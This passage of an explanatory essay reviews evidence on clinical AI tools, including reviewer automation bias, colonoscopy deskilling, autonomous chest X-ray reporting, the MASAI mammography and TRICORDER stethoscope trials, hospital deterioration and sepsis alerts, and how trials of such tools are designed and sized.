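However, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were better at overturning a wrong first opinion from an AI than one from a colleague, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

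*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real care, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. That is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show how the doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment.

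Warning doctors that an AI's recommendation may be wrong could help them review it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). But if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the traffic light could show green for a wrong answer and make doctors more likely to accept it.

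### Does using AI wear away skill?

A clinician who can read an image unaided today may lose that ability after years of AI help. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

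The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a clear drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Other things also changed in the same months. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that heavier workloads could explain the fall, and questioned whether doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months. They may have changed their habits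 instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

Colonoscopies done with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Either rushed doctors or doctors who had stopped searching as hard would produce that pattern. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

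Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
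| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed, but the interval for experienced doctors is wide enough to allow a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The two studies also addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so a temporary habit of relying on the software could have faded. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not, and a trial that did could show more clearly whether using AI makes doctors perform worse without it.

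In an exchange of letters about the Polish study, its researchers called it hypothesis-generating. In the same exchange, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that doctors may be moving their attention to other useful tasks. They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular practice with the AI off. Both seem worth doing even if the Polish result is wrong, because software sometimes fails.

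### Testing the reviewer

A hospital can test its reviewers much as it tests a device, most directly by planting errors. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends training in which staff practise overriding incorrect results away from patients, and a hospital could score the same exercise. Suppose a radiologist reviews 50 wrong outputs mixed with several hundred right ones and rejects 40 of the wrong ones. That is 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. The exercise must include right outputs because otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

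The errors should also be rare. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the recommendations given to one group were wrong, and in the mammography experiment 30% of the later ones were wrong. Errors that frequent may make some readers more careful, so we can't tell from these experiments how often a radiologist would catch an error if only one output in a hundred were wrong.

Blinded second reads test reviewers on their ordinary work. A second radiologist reads a random sample of X-rays without seeing the device's output or the first report, and a third settles any disagreement. Because the sample includes X-rays for which the first radiologist accepted the device's output, the second read can reveal errors that the radiologist and the device shared.

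Software can reduce the work of second reading, but it makes the check less complete. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, AI compared 25,104 chest X-rays with radiologists' finished reports and found 5,289 discrepancies. An outside radiologist narrowed these to 47, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 as clinically relevant misses, including 25 lung nodules and 6 collapsed lungs. The true number of misses could be higher because nobody rechecked the X-rays on which the software and the report agreed.

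Viewing times are the easiest but weakest test of whether a clinician's review added anything. If a radiologist approved 60 reports in ten minutes, review probably added little. But an expert can dismiss an obvious false flag in seconds, and an image may stay open for five minutes only because the radiologist was interrupted. Viewing times are therefore more useful for choosing whose work to check than for judging that work.

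### When no radiologist reads the X-ray

An autonomous device's output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the individual case. One proposed use is to let software report normal chest X-rays by itself and send the rest to radiologists. Nash and colleagues say that Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and cite an estimate of 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report.

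The company Oxipit already has a CE mark for software that does this. But British rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off every report, so as of April 2026 hospitals there could not legally use the software without that sign-off.

Most of the monitoring described so far is lost when no radiologist reviews the X-rays. No one can override an output before it takes effect, so there is no override rate to track. The X-rays the device clears also have no radiologist's report to compare it with in an audit. Nash and colleagues expect too few incident reports to replace this monitoring, and propose that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the AI calls normal.

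Suppose the software clears 20,000 X-rays a year, and radiologists re-read 1,000 of them and find nothing wrong. By the 3/*n* rule, that rules out a miss rate above about 0.3%. But a miss rate of 0.3% would still mean 60 patients a year got a wrong normal report, and re-reading 1,000 X-rays would catch about three of them. Sampling can show that the software has become unsafe, but it leaves most individual errors uncorrected.

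The sample would work best if the hospital mixed these X-rays, unmarked, into radiologists' ordinary lists, so that the radiologists didn't know the AI had cleared them. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees may never acquire it. The sample could also help with both problems.

### How much do these systems miss?

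*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies. The figures below come from its counts for five of them.

| Study | Abnormal X-rays that the AI cleared | Cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| England (East Kent), 993 X-rays | 3 of 500 (0.6%) | 3 of 390 (0.8%) |
| UK, 3,887 X-rays | 13 of 3,307 (0.4%) | 13 of 583 (2.2%) |
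| UK, 3,229 X-rays | 147 of 2,671 (5.5%) | 147 of 545 (27%) |
| Denmark, 1,529 X-rays | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 10 of 130 (7.7%) |
| India, about 1 million X-rays | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) | 1,011 of 1,010,825 (0.1%) |

The two columns can give opposite impressions. The Indian system missed a third of abnormal X-rays, yet only one in a thousand of its "normal" reports was wrong, because so few people in that study had anything abnormal. A maker could truthfully advertise the second figure. The Danish system missed under 1% of abnormal X-rays, but one in 13 of those it cleared was abnormal, because most of the patients had something wrong. (The third system sorted X-rays by urgency, so it's a harsh test to judge it as a stand-alone reporter.)

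Small samples also make miss rates uncertain. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* reports that software missed 2 of 64 abnormal X-rays, or 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 11%.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice. Their strongest evidence is Vasilev's own study of 575,549 X-rays in Russia, which had 290 misses, and no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays. The absence of false alarms would be astonishing. The counts also imply that 45% of the X-rays were abnormal, although these were preventive examinations and their review puts the usual share between 1% and 20%. The reference standard would need an independent check before anyone relied on these figures.

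### Should the radiologist be removed?

The best argument for removing the clinician's review is that the clinician's reading may be late or hurried. Requiring a human to sign the report doesn't help a patient with cancer whose image waits unread for a month. Human readers also miss things, as the 35 confirmed misses show, and unlike software, they get tired by the end of a shift.

The saving may be modest, however. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* estimates a 15% cut in the work of reporting chest X-rays, and cites earlier studies that found 8% to 17%. The Danish system cleared only 130 of 1,529 X-rays. The X-rays left for radiologists would be harder on average, so the share of time saved could be smaller than the share of X-rays cleared.

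Nash and colleagues also note that there is no agreed definition of "normal" and no agreement on who is liable for a missed abnormality. Even a correct "normal" result can mislead, because a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan. In a survey they cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported its autonomous use.

The case for removing the radiologist's review is strongest where reports are very late, few patients have anything wrong, and the hospital has tested the software on its own X-rays without using the results in care. It is much weaker in hospitals like the Danish ones, where most patients have something abnormal and the software can clear few X-rays. In either setting, the treating doctor should be able to see that no radiologist has read the image and to request a radiologist's reading, an option that Nash and colleagues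 include in their proposed workflow.

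## Do patients fare better, and can the AI be credited?

A patient may be no better off even when the device is right and the clinician checks it carefully. Several steps must follow the device's output before the patient can benefit, and the benefit can be lost at any of them.

Suppose 100 patients on a hospital's wards will get worse this month unless somebody steps in, and the hospital has a deterioration alert. The percentages are invented:

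| Step | Share who get through | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The alert flags the patient in time | 80% | 80 |
| A nurse or doctor sees the alert | 90% | 72 |
| They believe it | 70% | 50 |
| They act soon enough | 80% | 40 |
| The treatment works | 25% | 10 |

If ten patients avoid getting worse after an AI alert, the alert deserves credit for fewer than ten, because nurses on their ordinary rounds would have caught some of them anyway. Only a comparison with similar patients cared for without the alert can show how many the alert helped.

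If the maker improves the model so that it flags 90 of the 100, the final number rises from 10 to 11. If staff instead believe 90% of the alerts they see, up from 70%, it rises from 10 to 13. So a trial may find no benefit even when the model is excellent. A mediocre model may still save lives if a good emergency team responds to its alerts.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to that arrangement or to AI-supported reading, in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10 and one read the rest, all with help from the software's findings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main outcome, the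 rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

Interval cancers are a much closer proxy for deaths than the number of cancers found. MASAI therefore covers most of the steps from the software's score, through the radiologists' decisions, to an outcome that matters to the woman.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
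|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of generally more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), with about 82 women affected compared with 93. The data are consistent with AI-supported reading reducing interval cancers by about a third or increasing them by 18%.

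MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, like the test the Fibresolve update had to pass. It had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI, and the confidence interval's upper limit of 18% fell just inside that margin. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported reading isn't much worse than reading by two radiologists at preventing interval cancers, but not that it is better.

The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but the news coverage was less careful. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, announced that it had "contributed to a 12% reduction" (ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026)), and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also presented the reduction as achieved. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by an expert panel, gave the same figure but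 correctly called it nonsignificant. The company also advertised 27% fewer aggressive cancers. That figure comes from the 43 and 59 in the table, and a rough 95% interval for their ratio runs from about half as many to 8% more.

The rise in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers. According to the expert panel, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. If interval cancers had been equally common in both groups, at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from fewer interval cancers.

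Some of those extra cancers would otherwise have been found at the next screening, when they might have needed harsher treatment. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them did her no good. The panel leans towards a benefit because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which are more often suspected of being overdiagnosed. A benefit is therefore likely, but two years of follow-up can't confirm it.

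Non-inferiority is still valuable here because AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to the panel. A screening service short of radiologists could use the time saved for women waiting for a diagnosis. It is less clear how widely the result applies. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists were fairly experienced.

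### A stethoscope that most practices stopped using

In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) tested a stethoscope that had to fit into a family doctor's appointment. It records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical signals, and three algorithms then give yes-or-no answers on weak pumping by the heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) and valve disease. The trial randomly assigned 96 British practices to receive the stethoscopes with training and 109 to carry on as usual. The practices had about 1.55 million registered patients.

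After a year, practices with the stethoscope had not diagnosed more heart failure than practices without it. The rate ratio was 0.94 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02), so a rise of more than about 2% is unlikely.

Doctors seldom used the AI stethoscope, which limited its chance to affect patient outcomes. They made 12,725 recordings among 701,933 registered patients, or fewer than 2 per 100. By the end of the year, 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscope or used it rarely, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Mihir Kelshiker explained that the stethoscope added steps and was poorly integrated with the practices' electronic records.

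A second comparison was much more favorable. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that patients examined with the stethoscope received nearly twice as many new diagnoses of heart failure, and about three times as many diagnoses of irregular heart rhythms, as patients who weren't examined with it. Medcalf concludes that the device performed well and that low uptake limited its impact.

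That comparison isn't randomised. The researchers randomly chose which practices got stethoscopes, but doctors decided which patients to examine with them, and they chose people who were breathless or had swollen legs. Such people have more heart failure than other patients, whether or not a doctor uses the stethoscope. Kelshiker and colleagues describe the association as independent, so they adjusted for some differences, but a doctor's hunch that something is wrong with a patient's heart is rarely recorded.

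The trial's main result gives a way to check how much of the doubling could be real:

overall rise in diagnoses = share of expected cases among the examined patients × (true ratio − 1)

If the stethoscope doubled diagnoses among the patients examined with it, total diagnoses would rise by those patients' share of expected cases. They made up nearly 2% of all patients. If, given their symptoms, they were five times as likely as average to have heart failure, they would account for about 9% of expected cases. The practices should then have seen a rise of about 9%, which is well outside the interval. So the stethoscope may have helped some of the people examined, but it probably didn't come close to doubling their diagnoses.

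But Digital Health reported that two-thirds of the people flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or scan.

A health service deciding whether to buy stethoscopes for every practice should look at the randomised comparison, because it includes doctors who were given the device but didn't use it, and the service would have such doctors too. An engineer trying to improve the device would learn more from the visits in which a doctor used it.

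### Heart trials that measured deaths and strokes

*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 randomised trials, one of which, TRICORDER, supplied 92% of the patients. AI significantly improved the main outcome in 22 of the trials. Most of those outcomes measured early steps in care, such as how long a scan takes or how many patients receive a diagnosis. All six trials that timed a procedure found that AI made it faster. Ong and colleagues rated only seven of the 31 trials as having a low risk of bias, and the typical follow-up was six months.

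Three trials had what cardiologists call a hard endpoint, such as death or a stroke, as their main outcome, and the results of all three favoured AI. In one, atrial fibrillation came back less often when software guided cardiologists as they treated it through a catheter.

In another trial, of 21,603 stroke patients in China, researchers randomly assigned hospitals rather than individual patients to receive decision-support software. Over three months, the rate of new strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease was 26% lower in the hospitals with AI (hazard ratio 0.74, 95% interval 0.58 to 0.93). Ong and colleagues combined this trial with two small ones and calculated 11 fewer such events per 1,000 patients, but they rated the certainty of that estimate as low. More than 90% of the patients in the combined analysis came from the Chinese trial, so the analysis adds little independent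 confirmation.

Only the third trial had death from any cause as its main outcome. Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested software that reads hospital patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs) and warns the doctor when a patient's risk of dying looks high. The trial took place in Taiwan and involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

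Two findings from this trial support crediting the alert. The benefit appeared mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, as it should if the alert caused it, and those patients received more intensive care when their doctors got the warning. But fewer heart deaths among these patients would explain only part of the overall fall in deaths. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the control group. About a tenth of all patients were high-risk, so this amounts to roughly 17 fewer deaths, while total deaths fell by about 56. Most of the prevented deaths would therefore have to be from other causes, such as sepsis or cancer, and it is less obvious how an ECG warning would prevent those. The alert may have worked as a general prompt to look again at a very sick patient. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully explained the mechanism.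 Many of them could also earn money from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

An interval that reaches 0.99 barely excludes no effect, so a second trial would be welcome. The closest is a Taiwanese trial of a different ECG algorithm, which looks for a weak heart pump in hospital patients. Ong and colleagues report that it led to about 50% more new diagnoses. Doctors ordered about as many heart scans in both groups, so the software seems to have helped them choose the right patients to scan. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports no change in deaths, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (95% interval 0.84 to 1.17). The trial shows that AI can improve diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether patients will live longer, because the analysis covered only 30 days and drugs for a weak heart usually need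 more time to save many lives.

### Better care or better paperwork?

A sepsis trial from San Diego shows how a process measure can improve for reasons largely unrelated to the patient. American hospitals report how often they complete SEP-1, a bundle of steps for treating severe sepsis. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) reports the trial, in which a language model checked patients' records against the bundle. The trial randomly assigned 66 emergency doctors either to receive the model's feedback when a patient was discharged or to carry on as usual.

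The doctors who got feedback completed the bundle for 82.9% of patients, compared with 70.1% for the others. Deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The step that changed most was giving a large dose of fluid through a drip. It counted as incomplete for 3 of 180 patients in the feedback group and 16 of 121 in the other. That gap of 11.5 percentage points is nearly as large as the whole improvement. The paper calls this step "documentation-sensitive" because a patient can receive the fluid and still count as a failure if nobody recorded it properly. So the feedback may have taught doctors mainly to keep better records. The chief medical officer of Clariyon, the company behind it, told Clinical Trials Arena that the tool "actively drives proactive clinical interventions", but the trial doesn't establish this.

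The trial also doesn't rule out that the feedback saves lives. With 301 patients, it could reliably have detected only a very large effect, such as a fall in deaths from 10% to about 2%. One physician who rated the paper for McMaster University's evidence service pointed out that doctors knew which group they were in, and that this could have affected which patients they took on, as the uneven split of 180 and 121 patients might suggest.

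A randomised trial supports a smaller claim for sepsis alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which included 598 emergency patients at one American hospital and used an alert that also notified a pharmacist. With the alert, patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5.

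### When nobody randomised

Taj and colleagues found nine studies of AI systems in live use in general adult medicine. Four reported fewer deaths, and three of those four were not randomised.

#### TREWS

TREWS is a sepsis alert that a doctor or nurse can confirm or dismiss. Five American hospitals used it to monitor about 590,000 patients, and the main analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis. Scientific American reported that the results suggested earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths. But the researchers compared patients by whether a clinician confirmed their alert promptly. Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so the study can't show what would have happened without one.

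Patients who get a prompt response also differ from those who don't. In an invented example where the speed of response has no effect on survival, a hospital has 1,000 patients with obvious sepsis, of whom 10% die, and 1,000 with puzzling symptoms, of whom 20% die. Clinicians respond promptly to 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the puzzling ones.

| | Prompt response | Late response |
|---|---|---|
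| Obvious cases | 800 (80 die) | 200 (20 die) |
| Puzzling cases | 400 (80 die) | 600 (120 die) |
| Share who die | 13.3% | 17.5% |

A prompt response appears to cut deaths by about a quarter, although it prevented none. Statistical adjustment can correct for differences that the hospital recorded, such as age and blood pressure, but not for how puzzling a case was, because the patient's record doesn't include that.

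#### COMPOSER

COMPOSER is another sepsis alert, sent to nurses in the same San Diego emergency departments. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared the 705 days before the alert was introduced with the 145 days after. They used the earlier period to forecast the death rate without the alert, and found that the actual rate was 1.9 percentage points lower (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative reduction of 17%.

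The patients here were grouped by whether they were treated before or after the alert was introduced, not by a doctor's choice as with TREWS. But the earlier period ran from January 2021 to December 2022 and included several waves of COVID-19, while the later one covered a single winter and early spring. The forecast was meant to allow for such changes, but its accuracy depends on the information in it.

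An alert can also change who counts as having sepsis. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 sepsis patients die, or 11%. The alert then prompts doctors to diagnose sepsis in another 150 people with mild infections, 3 of whom die. The death rate among sepsis patients falls to 9.8%, even though no lives were saved. Researchers can guard against this by also counting deaths among everyone who came to the emergency department.

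#### Epic's deterioration index

The largest recent claim concerns the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each hospital patient's risk every 15 minutes. In a study published in NEJM AI in July 2026, researchers followed 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals of RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey. The death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The odds of death were 18% lower with adjustment for patients' risk and 24% lower without it, so part of the fall came from a change in the patients.

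When a patient reaches the highest risk category, the system calls a rapid response team, which brings intensive care skills to the ward. The share of stays with such a call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, a good sign because it shows that staff saw the alerts and acted on them. The extra calls affected about 12 stays in every 100, and the adjusted fall in deaths is a little over 3 in every 100. If the extra calls account for the whole fall, about one in four of them saved a life. That seems too high, especially as transfers to intensive care didn't significantly increase. The teams may also have reached other patients sooner, but something else probably contributed to the fall in deaths.

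Several other changes could explain the fall in deaths. Alongside the risk index, RWJBarnabas introduced a sepsis alert and a new process for reviewing deaths, according to AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the hospitals were also still switching to Epic's record system, with completion due in October 2024. A new record system can change how often nurses enter a patient's pulse or breathing rate, and the index uses those entries to identify high-risk patients.

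The researchers don't credit the algorithm alone either. They attribute the result to training, greater awareness, alerts and response teams working together. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm". A hospital that switches on the index already in its Epic software without paying for a response team may therefore not see the same benefit.

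Hospitals can improve on before-and-after comparisons without randomising. If an alert goes off at a score of 60, a patient who scores 60 gets it and one who scores 59 doesn't, though the first is hardly sicker. Comparing patients just above and below the threshold therefore removes most of the difference in how sick they are. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study the same index on four wards of one hospital. Its main outcome combined several kinds of emergency escalation, such as a transfer to intensive care. The method measures the alert's effect only near the threshold, so it can't show whether the alert helps someone who scores 90.

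### How many patients does it take?

Randomised trials with deaths as the main outcome are rare partly because they have to be so large. To compare two death rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, a trial needs about this many patients in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at the usual 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%:

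*n* = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0819) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 13,500

| Fall in deaths | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| 10% to 8% | 3,200 |
| 10% to 9% | 13,500 |
| 10% to 9.5% | 55,200 |

Halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs to detect it. A trial can therefore be too small to detect an AI's benefit if a step between the AI's output and the patient's outcome often fails. For example, if an alert would cut deaths from 10% to 9% when staff respond to it, but they respond only half the time, the trial needs 55,200 patients per group instead of 13,500.

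By the same formula, researchers would need nearly 590,000 women in each group to show that the 12% difference in MASAI was real, about 11 times as many as they had. The Taiwanese ECG trial had about 8,000 patients per group but needed 12,100 for an effect of the size it found, so its chance of detecting such an effect was only about 60%. When trials of that size reach significance, they tend to exaggerate the benefit, because smaller estimates would have missed the cut-off.

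A single hospital with 2,000 suitable patients a year would need more than 13 years to test for a fall from 10% to 9%. Ten such hospitals together could do it in 16 months.

### Turning a rollout into a trial

Randomising individual patients works badly for an alert, because a nurse who gets alerts for half of her patients may also watch the other half more closely. In a cluster-randomised trial such as TRICORDER, researchers instead assign whole wards, practices or hospitals.

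Assigning whole wards rather than individual patients requires a larger trial, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits and tend to have similar outcomes. The correction is the same as for repeated drafts of an X-ray report, with wards in place of X-rays and patients in place of drafts. With 500 patients per ward and a correlation ρ of only 0.002, the trial has to be twice as large, with 27,000 patients from 54 wards in each group.

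Trials on that scale are possible. NEJM Journal Watch describes one with 74 hospital units in two American health systems and about 60,000 admissions. The in-hospital death rate was 0.55% on units with the early warning system and 0.95% on the others, a difference of one death for every 250 admissions. This is some of the best evidence that an AI alert can save lives, but a relative reduction of more than 40% is so large that the trial needs repeating elsewhere.

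Credit is also hard to assign because the system, CONCERN, looks for patterns in nurses' notes that suggest they are watching a patient more closely than usual, according to its protocol (*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*). So a nurse was already worried, and the software made that worry visible to others. A hospital with too few nurses to notice problems might benefit much less from it.

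In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital eventually gets the device, and researchers draw lots for the order:

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals 1–3 | No alert | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Hospitals 4–6 | No alert | No alert | Alert | Alert |
| Hospitals 7–9 | No alert | No alert | No alert | Alert |

From April to September, some hospitals have the alert and others don't, so a heatwave or a new treatment guideline affects both groups. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, chose this design for a system without AI because simultaneous events can badly distort a before-and-after study. In Ong and colleagues' review, a stepped-wedge trial of 243 stroke patients found that AI reading of brain scans, paired with a phone app, got patients to the clot-removal procedure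 about 11 minutes sooner. The design's weakness is that more hospitals have the alert as the year goes on, so analysts have to separate its effect from any other trend. An update halfway through would make that harder.

Many hospital groups introduce software one site at a time, without randomising the order. An alert for deteriorating patients was introduced this way at 19 American hospitals, with nurses at a remote centre reviewing the scores (Taj and colleagues). Among 43,949 hospital stays that reached the alert threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was running (95% interval 10% to 22%). This is more convincing than a before-and-after study because hospitals still waiting for the alert served as the comparison. But the hospitals that went first may have been better organised or more enthusiastic, which could explain some of the difference.

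Randomising the order in which hospitals get the alert would largely remove that doubt with very little extra effort. RWJBarnabas tested its alert at one hospital and then rolled it out rapidly to the other ten. Randomising the order of those ten and spreading the rollout over a year could have made the study much stronger. Making some hospitals wait is easier to justify ethically than withholding alerts from individual patients, since a group that can't train every hospital's staff at once has to make some hospitals wait anyway.

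A hospital group could run a trial to test whether the AI is worth paying for. Some wards would send a response team based on an AI score, and others would send the same team based on a simple public score that nurses can add up from pulse, breathing and blood pressure. If patients did equally well in both groups of wards, the hospitals could keep the team and drop the AI licence. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared three commercial AI scores, including Epic's, with three such public scores at seven Connecticut hospitals. Because they used past records, their study shows how well the scores predict deterioration, but not which would save more patients.

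### How long does a result last?

The first women entered MASAI in April 2021, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. The trial tested version 1.7 of the Transpara software, but version 2.1 had been available since December 2024.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 stored mammograms from Norway. In MASAI, a second radiologist read only the mammograms that scored 10.

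| Mammograms with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 117,709 | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |
| The 737 with cancers found at screening | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| The 200 followed by interval cancers | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| The 3,071 from women recalled without cancer | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |

The new version ranks mammograms better, with an AUC of 0.93, up from 0.91. It would send slightly more of them to a second radiologist. It gives a top score to more of the cancers that radiologists found, but not to more of the cancers that surfaced later, which were MASAI's main outcome. It also gives a top score to more women who turned out to be healthy, and Larsen and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how many extra recalls would follow.

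The chain gives a reasonable way to decide whether MASAI still applies after an update. If the update changes only the score, the radiologists' part of the process should work much as it did in the trial. For most services, testing the update on stored images and then closely monitoring recall and detection rates in the first months would be enough to keep relying on the result. By that standard, MASAI's finding that AI-supported reading is not much worse than reading by two radiologists probably still holds for version 2.1. Any claim that this version prevents more interval cancers would need new evidence. If the maker also changed what radiologists see on the screen, or a hospital let the software clear mammograms by itself, the later steps would be different and the trial would no longer cover them.

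Negative results can also become outdated when a tool changes. A more accurate algorithm wouldn't have improved the result in TRICORDER, because doctors weren't using the stethoscope. But a version that sent its findings straight to the patient's record might do better, and would be worth testing in a new trial.

This reasoning depends on knowing which version of the AI a trial tested. Ong and colleagues list missing version numbers among the most common faults in the reports they reviewed, and about a third of the 31 trials described the algorithm only as AI. Researchers could at least publish the version number and keep a set of test images, so that anyone can compare the next release with the one used in the trial.

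### From the average to one patient

In the Taiwanese ECG trial, the alert group had about 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The alert could have saved 7 people and harmed nobody, or it could have saved 17 and led to the deaths of 10 others, for example through complications of intensive care they didn't need. A trial can't show which happened, because the totals would be the same and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the alert.

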